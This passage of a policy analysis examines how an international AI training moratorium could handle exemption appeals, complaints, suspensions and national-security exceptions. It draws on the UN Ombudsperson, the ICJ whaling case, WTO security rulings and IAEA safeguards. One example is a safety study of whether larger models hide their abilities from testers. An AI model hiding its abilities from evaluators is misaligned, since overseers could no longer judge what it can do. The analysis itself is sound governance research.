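| Reconsideration by the authority | Weeks | Corrects mistakes of fact or arithmetic | Officials judge their colleagues' work |
| Independent tribunal | Months | Tests the reasons for a decision without having a stake in it | Needs experts whom the authority also wants to hire |
| National court | Often years | Can make a government obey its own law | Usually has no power over an international body |

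Reconsideration should come first because many disputes will be simple. If a reviewer counted eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, the error can be corrected in an afternoon. Officials who took no part in the original decision should reconsider it within perhaps 14 days.

A tribunal is better for disputes about the reviewers' judgment. Independent AI experts are scarce, so the tribunal should not repeat the whole technical review. A judge and two technical members could check whether the reviewers considered the evidence, applied the published test and explained their decision. If they did not, the tribunal would send the case to different reviewers.

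International organisations generally have immunity from lawsuits, so a Brazilian court probably could not order the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) to approve the consortium's training run. The court could rule on the Brazilian government's own actions, such as a decision not to report the run to the CTB.

The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, offers applicants none of these routes. Under Article XI, only a state that has joined the agreement may raise a concern, so the consortium has no standing, or right to bring a case. It would have to persuade Brazil to act for it, and Brazil might not want a quarrel with the United States over one hospital project. Brazil would also struggle to name a violation, because Article IV lets either inspector withhold approval and sets no test for doing so.

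Limiting standing to states is normal in arms control, where the duties fall on governments. But an authority that rules on individual projects is more like a UN sanctions committee that freezes one person's bank account. The UN has learned that denying such a person a hearing can endanger the whole sanctions system.

### The Kadi judgments and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. Every UN member state then had to freeze his assets. He could not see the evidence against him or put his case to anyone independent. The European Union carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which he challenged in the EU's courts.

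In September 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence and no effective review by a judge. The court claimed no power over the Security Council, but European governments now had a UN duty to freeze money that their own court would not let them freeze. The EU listed Kadi again, a lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2013.

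The Security Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to come off the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report observations, and the lower EU court held in 2010 that this was no substitute for a court. In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson make recommendations that take effect by default. The committee removed Kadi from the list in October 2012, after an Ombudsperson review.

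A national court could do the same to a training ban. If Brazil shut down the consortium's run on the CTB's orders, a Brazilian judge might cancel the shutdown because the consortium never got a hearing. The run would then be legal in Brazil but still breach the treaty. Giving applicants a fair hearing is therefore in the interest of governments that want the moratorium to hold.

An Ombudsperson case starts with four months of gathering information from governments, followed by two months of dialogue with the petitioner. Either stage can run two months longer. The Ombudsperson interviews petitioners and their lawyers and does independent research (United Nations, 2024), and normally keeps names confidential while a case is open. Governments do not always help; one state would have prevented the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person, so they spoke by video (United Nations, 2021).

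The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation. A recommendation to remove the person takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the listing or a member asks for the Security Council to decide. A single committee member, who can normally block a decision, therefore cannot keep someone on the list alone. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the listing, the person stays on the list.

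By 2024 the committee had decided 100 cases this way, according to the United Nations (2024). It granted 70 requests and denied 30, and removed 65 people and 28 organisations from the list. The success rate seems to have fallen, from 74% in the first 88 cases (65 granted) to 42% in the next twelve (five granted). Twelve cases are too few to establish a trend, and the petitioners with the strongest arguments may have applied early.

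A 70% success rate suggests that, without outside review, the committee would have left many people on the list for too long. It does not show that 70% of all listings were wrong. People with weak cases may never apply, and the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now, so some successful petitioners may have deserved their original listing.

An AI tribunal could copy the default rule for runs below the Strict Threshold, so that a ruling for the applicant would stand unless both the United States and China rejected it. For larger and riskier runs, the tribunal should only be able to order a new decision.

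The Ombudsperson's timetable is too slow for AI. Even without extensions, a successful case takes about nine months (four months, two months, up to 30 days for the committee, then 60 days). If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute allowed by the consortium's licence could by then do what would have taken about 2.3 times as much at the start. An applicant who wins a long appeal should therefore get a licence with a recalculated limit.

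### Complaints about another country's exemption

Suppose Argentina believes that Brazil is using its medical training run to build a general chatbot. Under Article XI, Argentina would notify Brazil, the CTB's Director-General and the Executive Council. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If Argentina was not satisfied, it could ask the Council to judge the matter or to send inspectors to the site.

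The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for the explanation. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, countries should first try to settle doubts between themselves whenever possible, but they keep their right to request an inspection. Scher and colleagues shortened the ten-day limit to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five days may be too long. They hope a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack a data centre.

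The Council, however, has no deadline. Brazil could answer within five days, and the two Council members could then discuss the answer until the training run was over.

The procedure works even worse if the complaint is about a Council member. If China complains about an American training run, the United States must still reply on time. But the Council approves inspections, finds violations and calls for sanctions only by consensus, so the United States can block all three. The complaints procedure would then fail in the kind of dispute that most needs a peaceful outlet, and China would have to rely on its own intelligence, and on sanctions or force.

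Barring the accused state from voting would not help while the Council has two members, because the accuser would then decide alone. The drafters could borrow another rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection that one country demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. In a Council of two, this rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members opposed it.

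A panel of three arbitrators could then decide whether the run matched its licence. Each side would choose one arbitrator, and those two would choose the third. The United States and China might refuse to be bound by the panel, but even a non-binding published opinion would help other governments judge whether a complaint was serious.

### Whaling in the Antarctic

In 2014 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on whether one country's research exemption was genuine. The 1946 whaling convention lets each government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The government must show its plan to the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission, but the committee can only comment.

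The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected, withdrew the objection in 1986, and began research whaling in the Antarctic the next season. Its first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its second, JARPA II, started in November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of the first. JARPA II raised the yearly target for minke whales from 400 to 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Sales of whale meat helped to pay for the research.

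Australia sued in May 2010, calling the programme commercial whaling in disguise. Japan replied that the country issuing a permit is best placed to judge the research. It first argued that the court should step in only if a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it accepted a test of objective reasonableness.

The International Court of Justice held in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) that the purpose of a State's whale hunt "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan had to explain the basis for its permits. The judges asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They did not ask whether the aims were important or whether Japan had chosen the best method. Officials could have other motives, and the research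 institute could sell the meat, but neither could justify killing more whales than the research needed.

Japan could not explain its sample sizes well. Its plan used a six-year research period for minke whales and a 12-year period for the other two species, although one of its main aims was to model competition among all three. A shorter period generally requires more whales. Japan gave one reason for the six years, then withdrew it and gave another, and its own expert called the choice "arbitrary". The total for minke whales came from separate calculations for six research topics, such as pregnancy rates and blubber thickness. The plan properly justified its choices for only one of the six, yet the choices kept leading to about 850 whales. The judges thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had picked the total first and worked backwards.

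By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to be reliable. The judges also found no study of whether researchers could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods. A 2007 paper that Japan cited called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had said the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

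The actual catch did further damage to Japan's case:

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial years at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two years at zero | None |

Japan attributed its low catches to a fire on its main ship and sabotage by activists. But the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage it described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research ran longer or the results were less precise, which made it harder to argue that the research needed 850 minke whales.

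The court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, but the permits were not "for purposes of" research. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan had pointed to only two peer-reviewed papers from it, and neither related to the programme's aims. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for JARPA II.

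Judge Yusuf, in a dissent at the International Court of Justice (2014), objected that the Scientific Committee, not judges, should evaluate research plans. He also thought it contradictory to call the whaling programme's activities scientific research and then deny that they were for purposes of research. The second objection seems weak, because a programme can include real research and still kill far more whales than that research needs. The first is more serious, but the majority relied mainly on missing or changing explanations, which judges are good at spotting.

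### What Japan did next

Japan ended JARPA II and designed a successor, NEWREP-A, to answer the judgment point by point. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice* lists a 12-year limit, a review after six years, an assessment of non-lethal methods and a backup plan for small catches. The new target was 333 minke whales a year. But Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) says a report on the proposal found that the plan still did not demonstrate a need to kill whales.

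Australia could not challenge the new programme in the same court, because on 6 October 2015 Japan withdrew its consent to ICJ cases about research on, or exploitation of, "living resources of the sea" (ILA Reporter, *Whaling Case Revisited*, 2015). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains in *ICJ and Japan* that the UN law of the sea treaty has its own procedure for such disputes, which allows scientific experts to take part.

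In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention. Japan would stop whaling in the Antarctic and resume commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018). The industry is still active. In August 2026 the operator of a Japanese whaling ship brought it to Hakata to encourage people there to eat whale meat, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

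The lawsuit over Japan's Antarctic whaling reduced the catch, and Japan obeyed the court's order. But a government that dislikes a ruling can withdraw from the court's jurisdiction and then from the treaty. An AI agreement should grant exemptions only to countries that accept its tribunal's jurisdiction, so that a country that later rejects the tribunal also loses its exemptions.

### Testing a run described as safety research

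Suppose a laboratory plans to train six models, with 10^22, 3×10^22, 10^23, 3×10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, to study whether larger models are better at hiding their abilities from testers. The five smaller models take 1.44×10^24 FLOP in total and need no exemption under the MIRI draft agreement. The largest takes 10^25 FLOP, which is 87% of the project's compute and ten times the Strict Threshold.

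A tribunal applying the whaling test would accept that the project involves research and concentrate on the largest model:

| Evidence in the whaling case | Question for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| No study of non-lethal methods | Did you check whether smaller or existing models could answer the question? |
| A total that Japan could not explain | Why 10^25 FLOP and not 3×10^24? |
| Useful results from smaller catches | Have you already drawn conclusions from the five smaller models? |
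| Meat sales that helped to fund the research | Would you train this model anyway, as a product? |
| Two papers from about 3,600 minke whales | What did you publish after your last exempted run? |
| No end date | What result would finish the project? |

The laboratory might have good answers, since a trend across five small models may not continue in a larger one.

The test has a large gap because the court did not judge whether Japan's aims were worthwhile. A laboratory could state its aim as "learning how models trained with 10^25 FLOP behave", which would require a model of that size. An AI tribunal would also have to judge whether the aim was important enough to justify the danger, as the ozone treaty's essential-use test requires.

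Much of the evidence against Japan also came from years of hunting. A tribunal that waited for similar evidence about a training run would be ruling on a finished model, so it should be willing to rule on the run's design alone, and to refuse permission if the laboratory cannot explain its size.

### Whether training stops during a challenge

A challenge has suspensive effect if it stops the disputed activity while the case is pending. During an applicant's appeal, a training run that was refused an exemption should not start, and one whose exemption was revoked should stay stopped, because running either before the decision could make the appeal pointless.

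A government's complaint about a licensed run is harder. The MIRI draft agreement requires a state to halt any run above the limits that it discovers, until the CTB approves it. But a complaint under Article XI does not by itself suspend a run that already has approval. The consortium could therefore get through much of its training before Brazil even has to explain itself:

| Time that training continues | Share of the run completed |
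|---|---|
| 36 hours | 7% |
| 5 days | 23% |
| 10 days | 45% |
| 22 days | 100% |

The whaling case took 46 months. Australia did not ask for an interim order, and Japan continued hunting while the case was pending. The consortium could have trained 63 models, one after another, in those 46 months.

Automatic suspension would be easy to abuse. At the assumed $192,000 a day, five idle days would cost the consortium $960,000. A rival government that sent three unproven complaints in a row could cost it $2.9 million, more than two-thirds of the price of the run.

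Most challenges should happen before training. If the public register lists a run 30 days before it starts, governments could have the first 14 days to object. The licensed country would then have five days to explain, and the arbitrators the remaining 11 to decide. An unresolved objection should delay the start, because waiting costs much less before the chips are reserved.

Once training begins, a complaint should require new evidence, such as power readings that do not match the log. A single on-call arbitrator could decide within 24 hours whether to suspend the run. In that time the consortium would complete less than 5% of its training. The arbitrator could also let training continue but forbid anyone to move or use the weights, which would be enough if the complaint concerned theft or resale.

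Suspension is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the complaint is right, *H* is the harm that a suspension would prevent if the complaint is right, and *C* is the loss from waiting if it is wrong.

- With a 5% chance that the complaint is right and a waiting cost of $960,000, the harm has to exceed 0.95 × $960,000 ÷ 0.05, or about $18 million.
- A run on 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or $24 million for five days. The harm would then have to exceed $456 million.

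A 5% suspicion might not be enough to justify stopping the medical model's training run, but it probably would be for a very large general-purpose model, since the feared harm could be far greater than $456 million. Although nobody can estimate *p* or *H* precisely, the calculation shows why the same weak evidence could justify stopping one run and not another.

### Who should pay for the wait

A developer who asks for an exception to a ban can reasonably plan for some delay. The 40 days in the consortium's proposed licence leave room for three five-day suspensions. But spare days in the licence do not pay for idle chips, and a public hospital project could run out of money before it ran out of time. The authority could divide the cost according to what the arbitrators find:

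- If the developer broke the licence or hid something, it pays its own costs.
- If the developer was honest but the authority should never have approved the run, the authority pays.
- If the complaint was reasonable but wrong, a common fund pays, and the authority adds the lost days to the licence.
- If the complaining government knew the complaint was false, that government pays.

Requiring every government to deposit $960,000 before filing a complaint would be simpler and would deter frivolous complaints, but it would also prevent poor countries from complaining while having little effect on rich ones.

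A common fund need not be expensive. Suppose that in a year with 100 licensed runs of the consortium's size, five have to stop for five days each because of reasonable but mistaken complaints. The fund would pay out $4.8 million, which is $48,000 for each of the 100 developers, or about 1% of the cost of a run.

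## National-security exceptions

Governments negotiating a moratorium will want a national-security exception that leaves their military and intelligence projects out of the ban, because a defence ministry would probably refuse to follow the ordinary exemption procedure. A medical consortium can show inspectors its training data and wait for an arbitrator's ruling, but a defence ministry would probably do neither.

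Governments have real reasons to want a national-security exemption. A general-purpose model that writes good software can also find flaws in an enemy's software, translate intercepted messages and plan supply routes, so the most capable civilian model is likely to be the most useful military one. A government also can't be sure that its rivals have stopped training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which leaves little time to respond to cheating. A proposed amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June would have the Pentagon prepare for the security implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

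The same reasons make an exception dangerous. If the most capable models are also the best for military use, the exception covers exactly the training runs that a moratorium is meant to stop. Secrecy would also keep out the reviewers and arbitrators who might notice a problem. A rival that could not inspect the exempt projects would probably claim an exception of its own.

Much military AI would not need an exception. For example, training a 1-billion-parameter image recogniser for drones on 100 billion tokens takes 6×10^20 FLOP, well below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft agreement. Armed forces could also keep using existing models. They would need an exception mainly to train the next generation of general-purpose models.

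Trade law, nuclear safeguards and the EU AI Act each offer a different model for a security exception.

### Trade law and the self-judging exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XXI lets a government break its trade commitments by taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken in a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

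The United States has long argued that this exception is self-judging. On that reading, the words "which it considers" apply to everything that follows, so the government invoking the exception also decides whether an emergency exists, and no panel can review its decision. This leaves room for odd claims, such as Sweden's in 1975, when it limited shoe imports because it said it needed a domestic industry that could make army boots.

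A WTO panel rejected the fully self-judging reading in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. Russia could define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be a plausible way of protecting those interests. The panel ruled for Russia because it found that Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

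The plausibility test is lenient, but a government can fail it. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers during a diplomatic crisis. It did not accept that the crisis excused Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate television channel.

In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States in four cases over its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each brought a case. The American government argued that imports were weakening industries on which national security depended. The panels found that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations.

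The American government rejected the rulings, said the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. The appeals kept the rulings from becoming binding. In 2025 the United States raised most of the tariffs to 50%.

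An AI treaty that copied Article XXI would have three problems:

- The condition would be easy to meet. The 2019 panel's definition of an emergency included "heightened tension or crisis", which two countries racing to build advanced AI could claim almost permanently. A later panel, on the labelling of goods from Hong Kong, wanted something closer to a breakdown in relations.
- The rulings would come too late. The Russian case took about 31 months from complaint to report and the Chinese steel case about 56, whereas the consortium's training run takes 22 days.
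- Other countries would have no good remedy. A WTO member that wins a case may eventually raise its own tariffs in return, but for AI the equivalent response would be to train another dangerous model.

### Nuclear material outside safeguards

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for their nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. Paragraph 14 lets a country take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor.

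The country must tell the IAEA about the activity. It must state that it will not use the material in a nuclear weapon, and that the activity breaks no earlier promise to use the material peacefully. The country and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. The country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

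The IAEA must agree to these arrangements, but its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting. It may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors therefore know how much material has left their control, but must rely on the country's account of what happens to it.

No country has yet used paragraph 14. Canada planned to buy nuclear-powered submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea. Australia may be the first, because it intends to acquire such submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The submarines' reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and outside experts estimate that one submarine's reactor contains hundreds of kilograms. Australia has said that it will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units and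 will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel. It is still negotiating the arrangement with the IAEA. Brazil, which does enrich uranium, is negotiating similar procedures for its own submarine.

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in 2021 that the Australian plan would set a damaging precedent. He worried less about Australia than about another country later using a submarine programme as cover for building a bomb. AI negotiators should expect the same problem, because even if the first government to claim an exception is fairly trustworthy, later ones may not be.

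Paragraph 14 is still a much better model for AI than Article XXI, because other countries are told about the exception and how much material it covers, and there is a way for it to end. But AI differs in an important respect. A country would have to cut open a sealed reactor and process the fuel before it could build a bomb, whereas a general-purpose model trained for military logistics might already be able to attack computer networks, with no further step for inspectors to detect.

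### The EU AI Act's exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. Under the Act, other governments therefore receive no notice of these systems, their quantity or their end date.

The main limit on the exemption is the word "exclusively". The Act applies to a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, it also applies if somebody later uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily. EU judges also keep some power to review national-security claims. In 2020 the Court of Justice held in a surveillance case that a government cannot escape EU law merely by claiming that it acted for national security.

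This approach suits a law that mainly regulates how people sell and use AI, because the duties can begin when a system enters civilian use. It would not suit a ban on training. A developer could train a general-purpose model under a defence contract and offer it to the public a year later, and the ordinary rules would apply only after the model had been trained.

### The wording of the MIRI draft agreement and S. 5493

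The MIRI draft agreement contains no defence exception to its limits on training. Under Article I, each party must refrain from developing superintelligence "by any means", and Article IV applies to training by governments as well as companies. A military project could in theory get a carve-out, but the United States and China could each veto the other's, so they would probably approve both countries' projects or neither.

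Article VII lets the CTB adapt its checks on military data centres to each site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", for example by using more automatic monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Their draft does not allow this, and operators would still have to switch off military chips that the CTB could not verify.

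Article V contains a smaller concession. In an emergency, parties can move AI chips for "safety or security reasons" without the usual advance notice and approval, as long as they report the transfer as soon as practicable. A military could abuse this to hide chips, although the CTB would later check that the transfer took place as reported.

Article XV of the draft also lets a country withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the agreement "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The words "if it decides" make this a self-judging clause, but the country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its large chip clusters abroad or make them permanently inoperable. It can still face sanctions or attack if it later works towards superintelligence.

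These terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. The Executive Council must approve whoever takes control of the exported chips and acts by consensus, so a departing Council member could apparently block every proposal. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries.

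The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would later need a charter from a new department to build or sell such systems. The summary by Sanders and Casar says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Neither that summary nor the accounts by Stan and Reason mention a defence exception.

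That leaves open whether the Pentagon could train such a model itself. American courts presume that "person" in a law excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. "Entity" may cover government departments, but the sponsors would do better to name federal agencies explicitly. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American law punishes private parties for building such weapons but allows the government to build them.

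The bill's list of forbidden traits would particularly affect defence work. The list includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call, and the ability to hack into computers, according to Reason. Nuclear weapons laboratories and military cyber units would have an obvious interest in both. The bill needs no withdrawal clause because Congress can amend an ordinary law at any time. Congress could add a defence exception years later in a long military spending bill, where few people might notice.

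### Should there be an exception at all?

The case against any exception is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever owns it. If developers cannot reliably control a very capable model, a military cannot either, and a military is more likely to connect it to weapons. Military secrecy would also make mistakes harder to catch. If two rival countries both use the exception, neither gains much of an advantage, and the world has two additional dangerous models.

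Supporters of a narrow exception answer that even a perfect ban would achieve very little without the United States or China. If these countries will join only with a defence exception, the realistic alternative may be no moratorium. A legal military project may also replace a secret one that no outsider could check.

The history of arms control gives each side some support. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no exception for keeping weapons, but it also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme after joining. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, partly because they were hard to detect. This exception made agreement possible, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

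Major powers have sometimes accepted a ban without keeping a reserve for military use. The United States and Russia both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. But their generals had come to see chemical weapons as much less useful than other weapons, and few generals see AI that way.

An exception should prevent more danger than it permits. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two rivals has a 30% chance of secretly training a large model under a total ban. With an exception, that chance falls to 10%, but each rival also trains one legal military model. Let *d* be the ratio of a legal model's danger to a secret model's danger.

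- Total ban: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.
- Exception: 2 × 0.1 + 2*d* = 0.2 + 2*d*.
- The exception is safer only if 0.2 + 2*d* is less than 0.6, so *d* must be below 0.2.

On these figures, an exception would be worthwhile only if a legal military model were less than a fifth as dangerous as a secret one. That might be possible for a small, closely supervised run. It is hard to believe for an exempt run that is secret and unlimited in size, so the broad exceptions in trade law and the AI Act would almost certainly do more harm than good. A narrow exception could be worthwhile if its limits held, which depends on how much a rival can check.

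### How to confine an exception

| Design | What a rival could still verify | What it could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors with security clearance | The chips, code and types of data at the site | Anything that the host hides from them |
| Fixed compute quota | The number of chips and the hours they are switched on | What the model is for, or whether other chips exist elsewhere |
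| Notice without details | That a data centre it has found is on the declared list | Whether the declared size and dates are true |
| Ban on self-judging | That an outside panel examined the claim, and its published reasons | Secret evidence that only the panel saw |
| Automatic expiry | That training stopped on the agreed date | Whether the armed forces still use the model |

**Foreign inspectors** could learn the most but are the hardest to arrange. Under the MIRI draft agreement, both the country requesting a challenge inspection and the country being inspected must approve the inspectors. The host will be reluctant to clear anyone who works closely with a rival's intelligence services, and the rival may not trust anyone else. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections",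 according to Roll Call, but opening a military site would go much further.

Inspectors can sometimes check a site without going inside. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors waited outside certain former missile factories and could weigh vehicles as they left, and sometimes X-ray them. Exit checks would work less well for AI, since someone could carry a model's weights out in a pocket. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure a secret weapon component and show only whether it passed, but they never put it into use. A similar system could test a model inside a military data centre and report only whether it exceeded an agreed level of ability, provided both sides trusted the computer running the test.

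**A fixed compute quota** requires the least access to secrets. Negotiators could limit the number of chips at the site so that even perfect use of them could not exceed the quota. Take a quota of 10^25 FLOP a year, and assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is twice as fast as at 16-bit:

- One chip at full theoretical speed: 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 6.2×10^22 FLOP a year.
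- Chips allowed all year: 10^25 ÷ 6.2×10^22 ≈ 160.
- A cluster of 4,000 chips: 160 ÷ 4,000 × 365 ≈ 15 days of operation a year.

A rival state could check compliance without seeing any code by counting the chips once, sealing the room and monitoring the power line. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 4,000 of them draw about 2.8 megawatts, and it would be fairly obvious if they ran outside the two permitted weeks each year. A defence ministry would object that chips never reach full speed in practice. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would get only about 2×10^24 FLOP from its quota.

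However, the quota would let the ministry spend all 10^25 FLOP on improving an existing frontier model, a hundred times what the MIRI draft agreement allows for post-training. The result could be more dangerous than any new model trained with the same amount of compute. The exception should therefore keep the ordinary limit on post-training, and inspectors would need to check which model weights the ministry brings into the room.

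**Notice without details** would resemble paragraph 14. Each country would declare the location, number of chips, dates and total compute of its military runs, but not their purpose. Like a public register, this would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack and make any undeclared site a clear violation.

Large undeclared sites are easier for a rival to find than small ones. Satellites can usually spot a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could exceed the Strict Threshold in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of 1,000, so foreign governments would have to rely more on sales records, informants and inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels. But they also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and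 a million H100s into China, so sales records could miss many chips.

Whistleblowers would be especially valuable at military sites, because foreign spies find them hard to enter. The MIRI draft agreement forbids governments to prosecute people who report violations in good faith, and offers those people asylum. A defence exception would need a clause stating that military secrecy laws do not override this protection. Otherwise an engineer could go to prison for revealing that a model declared to be for logistics was ten times its stated size.

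**A ban on self-judging** would let an outside panel, rather than the government claiming the exception, decide whether a project met the conditions. The panel could apply the objective test from the International Court of Justice's whaling judgment and ask whether the size of the training run was reasonable for its stated purpose. Governments will want to withhold evidence, as Article XXI of the GATT allows. The rules could permit this but deny the exception if the remaining evidence was too weak. The panel should also rule before training starts, because a later ruling may achieve little against a powerful country, as the WTO steel cases show.

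Both the individual project and the exception itself should **expire automatically**. Renewing the exception should require a new decision by all the main powers, so that none of them could extend it alone. The quota could also shrink each year. If training methods become three times as efficient annually, cutting the quota by two-thirds a year would keep the effective compute it allows constant. A quota of 10^25 FLOP would then fall to the Strict Threshold in about two years and one month, and the exception would end unless somebody made a case for extending it. Any model that moved to civilian use before then should immediately need an ordinary licence.

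These designs work best together. The quota limits the damage if a government lies about its purpose, while notice and whistleblowers make it harder to build a second site. Even together, they could not show that a permitted model was safe, so a total ban on general-purpose military training runs above the threshold is the better opening position. Specialised defence models could use the same carve-outs as medical ones, with security-cleared reviewers and the graded confidentiality that other sensitive projects would get.

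If the United States and China insisted on quotas for national-security training, negotiators would have to decide which other countries get one. Giving quotas only to those two would draw the same complaint long made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. But if a hundred countries each had a quota of 10^25 FLOP a year, ten allies could pool theirs to train a single model with 10^26. The limit would therefore have to apply to each model as well as each country.
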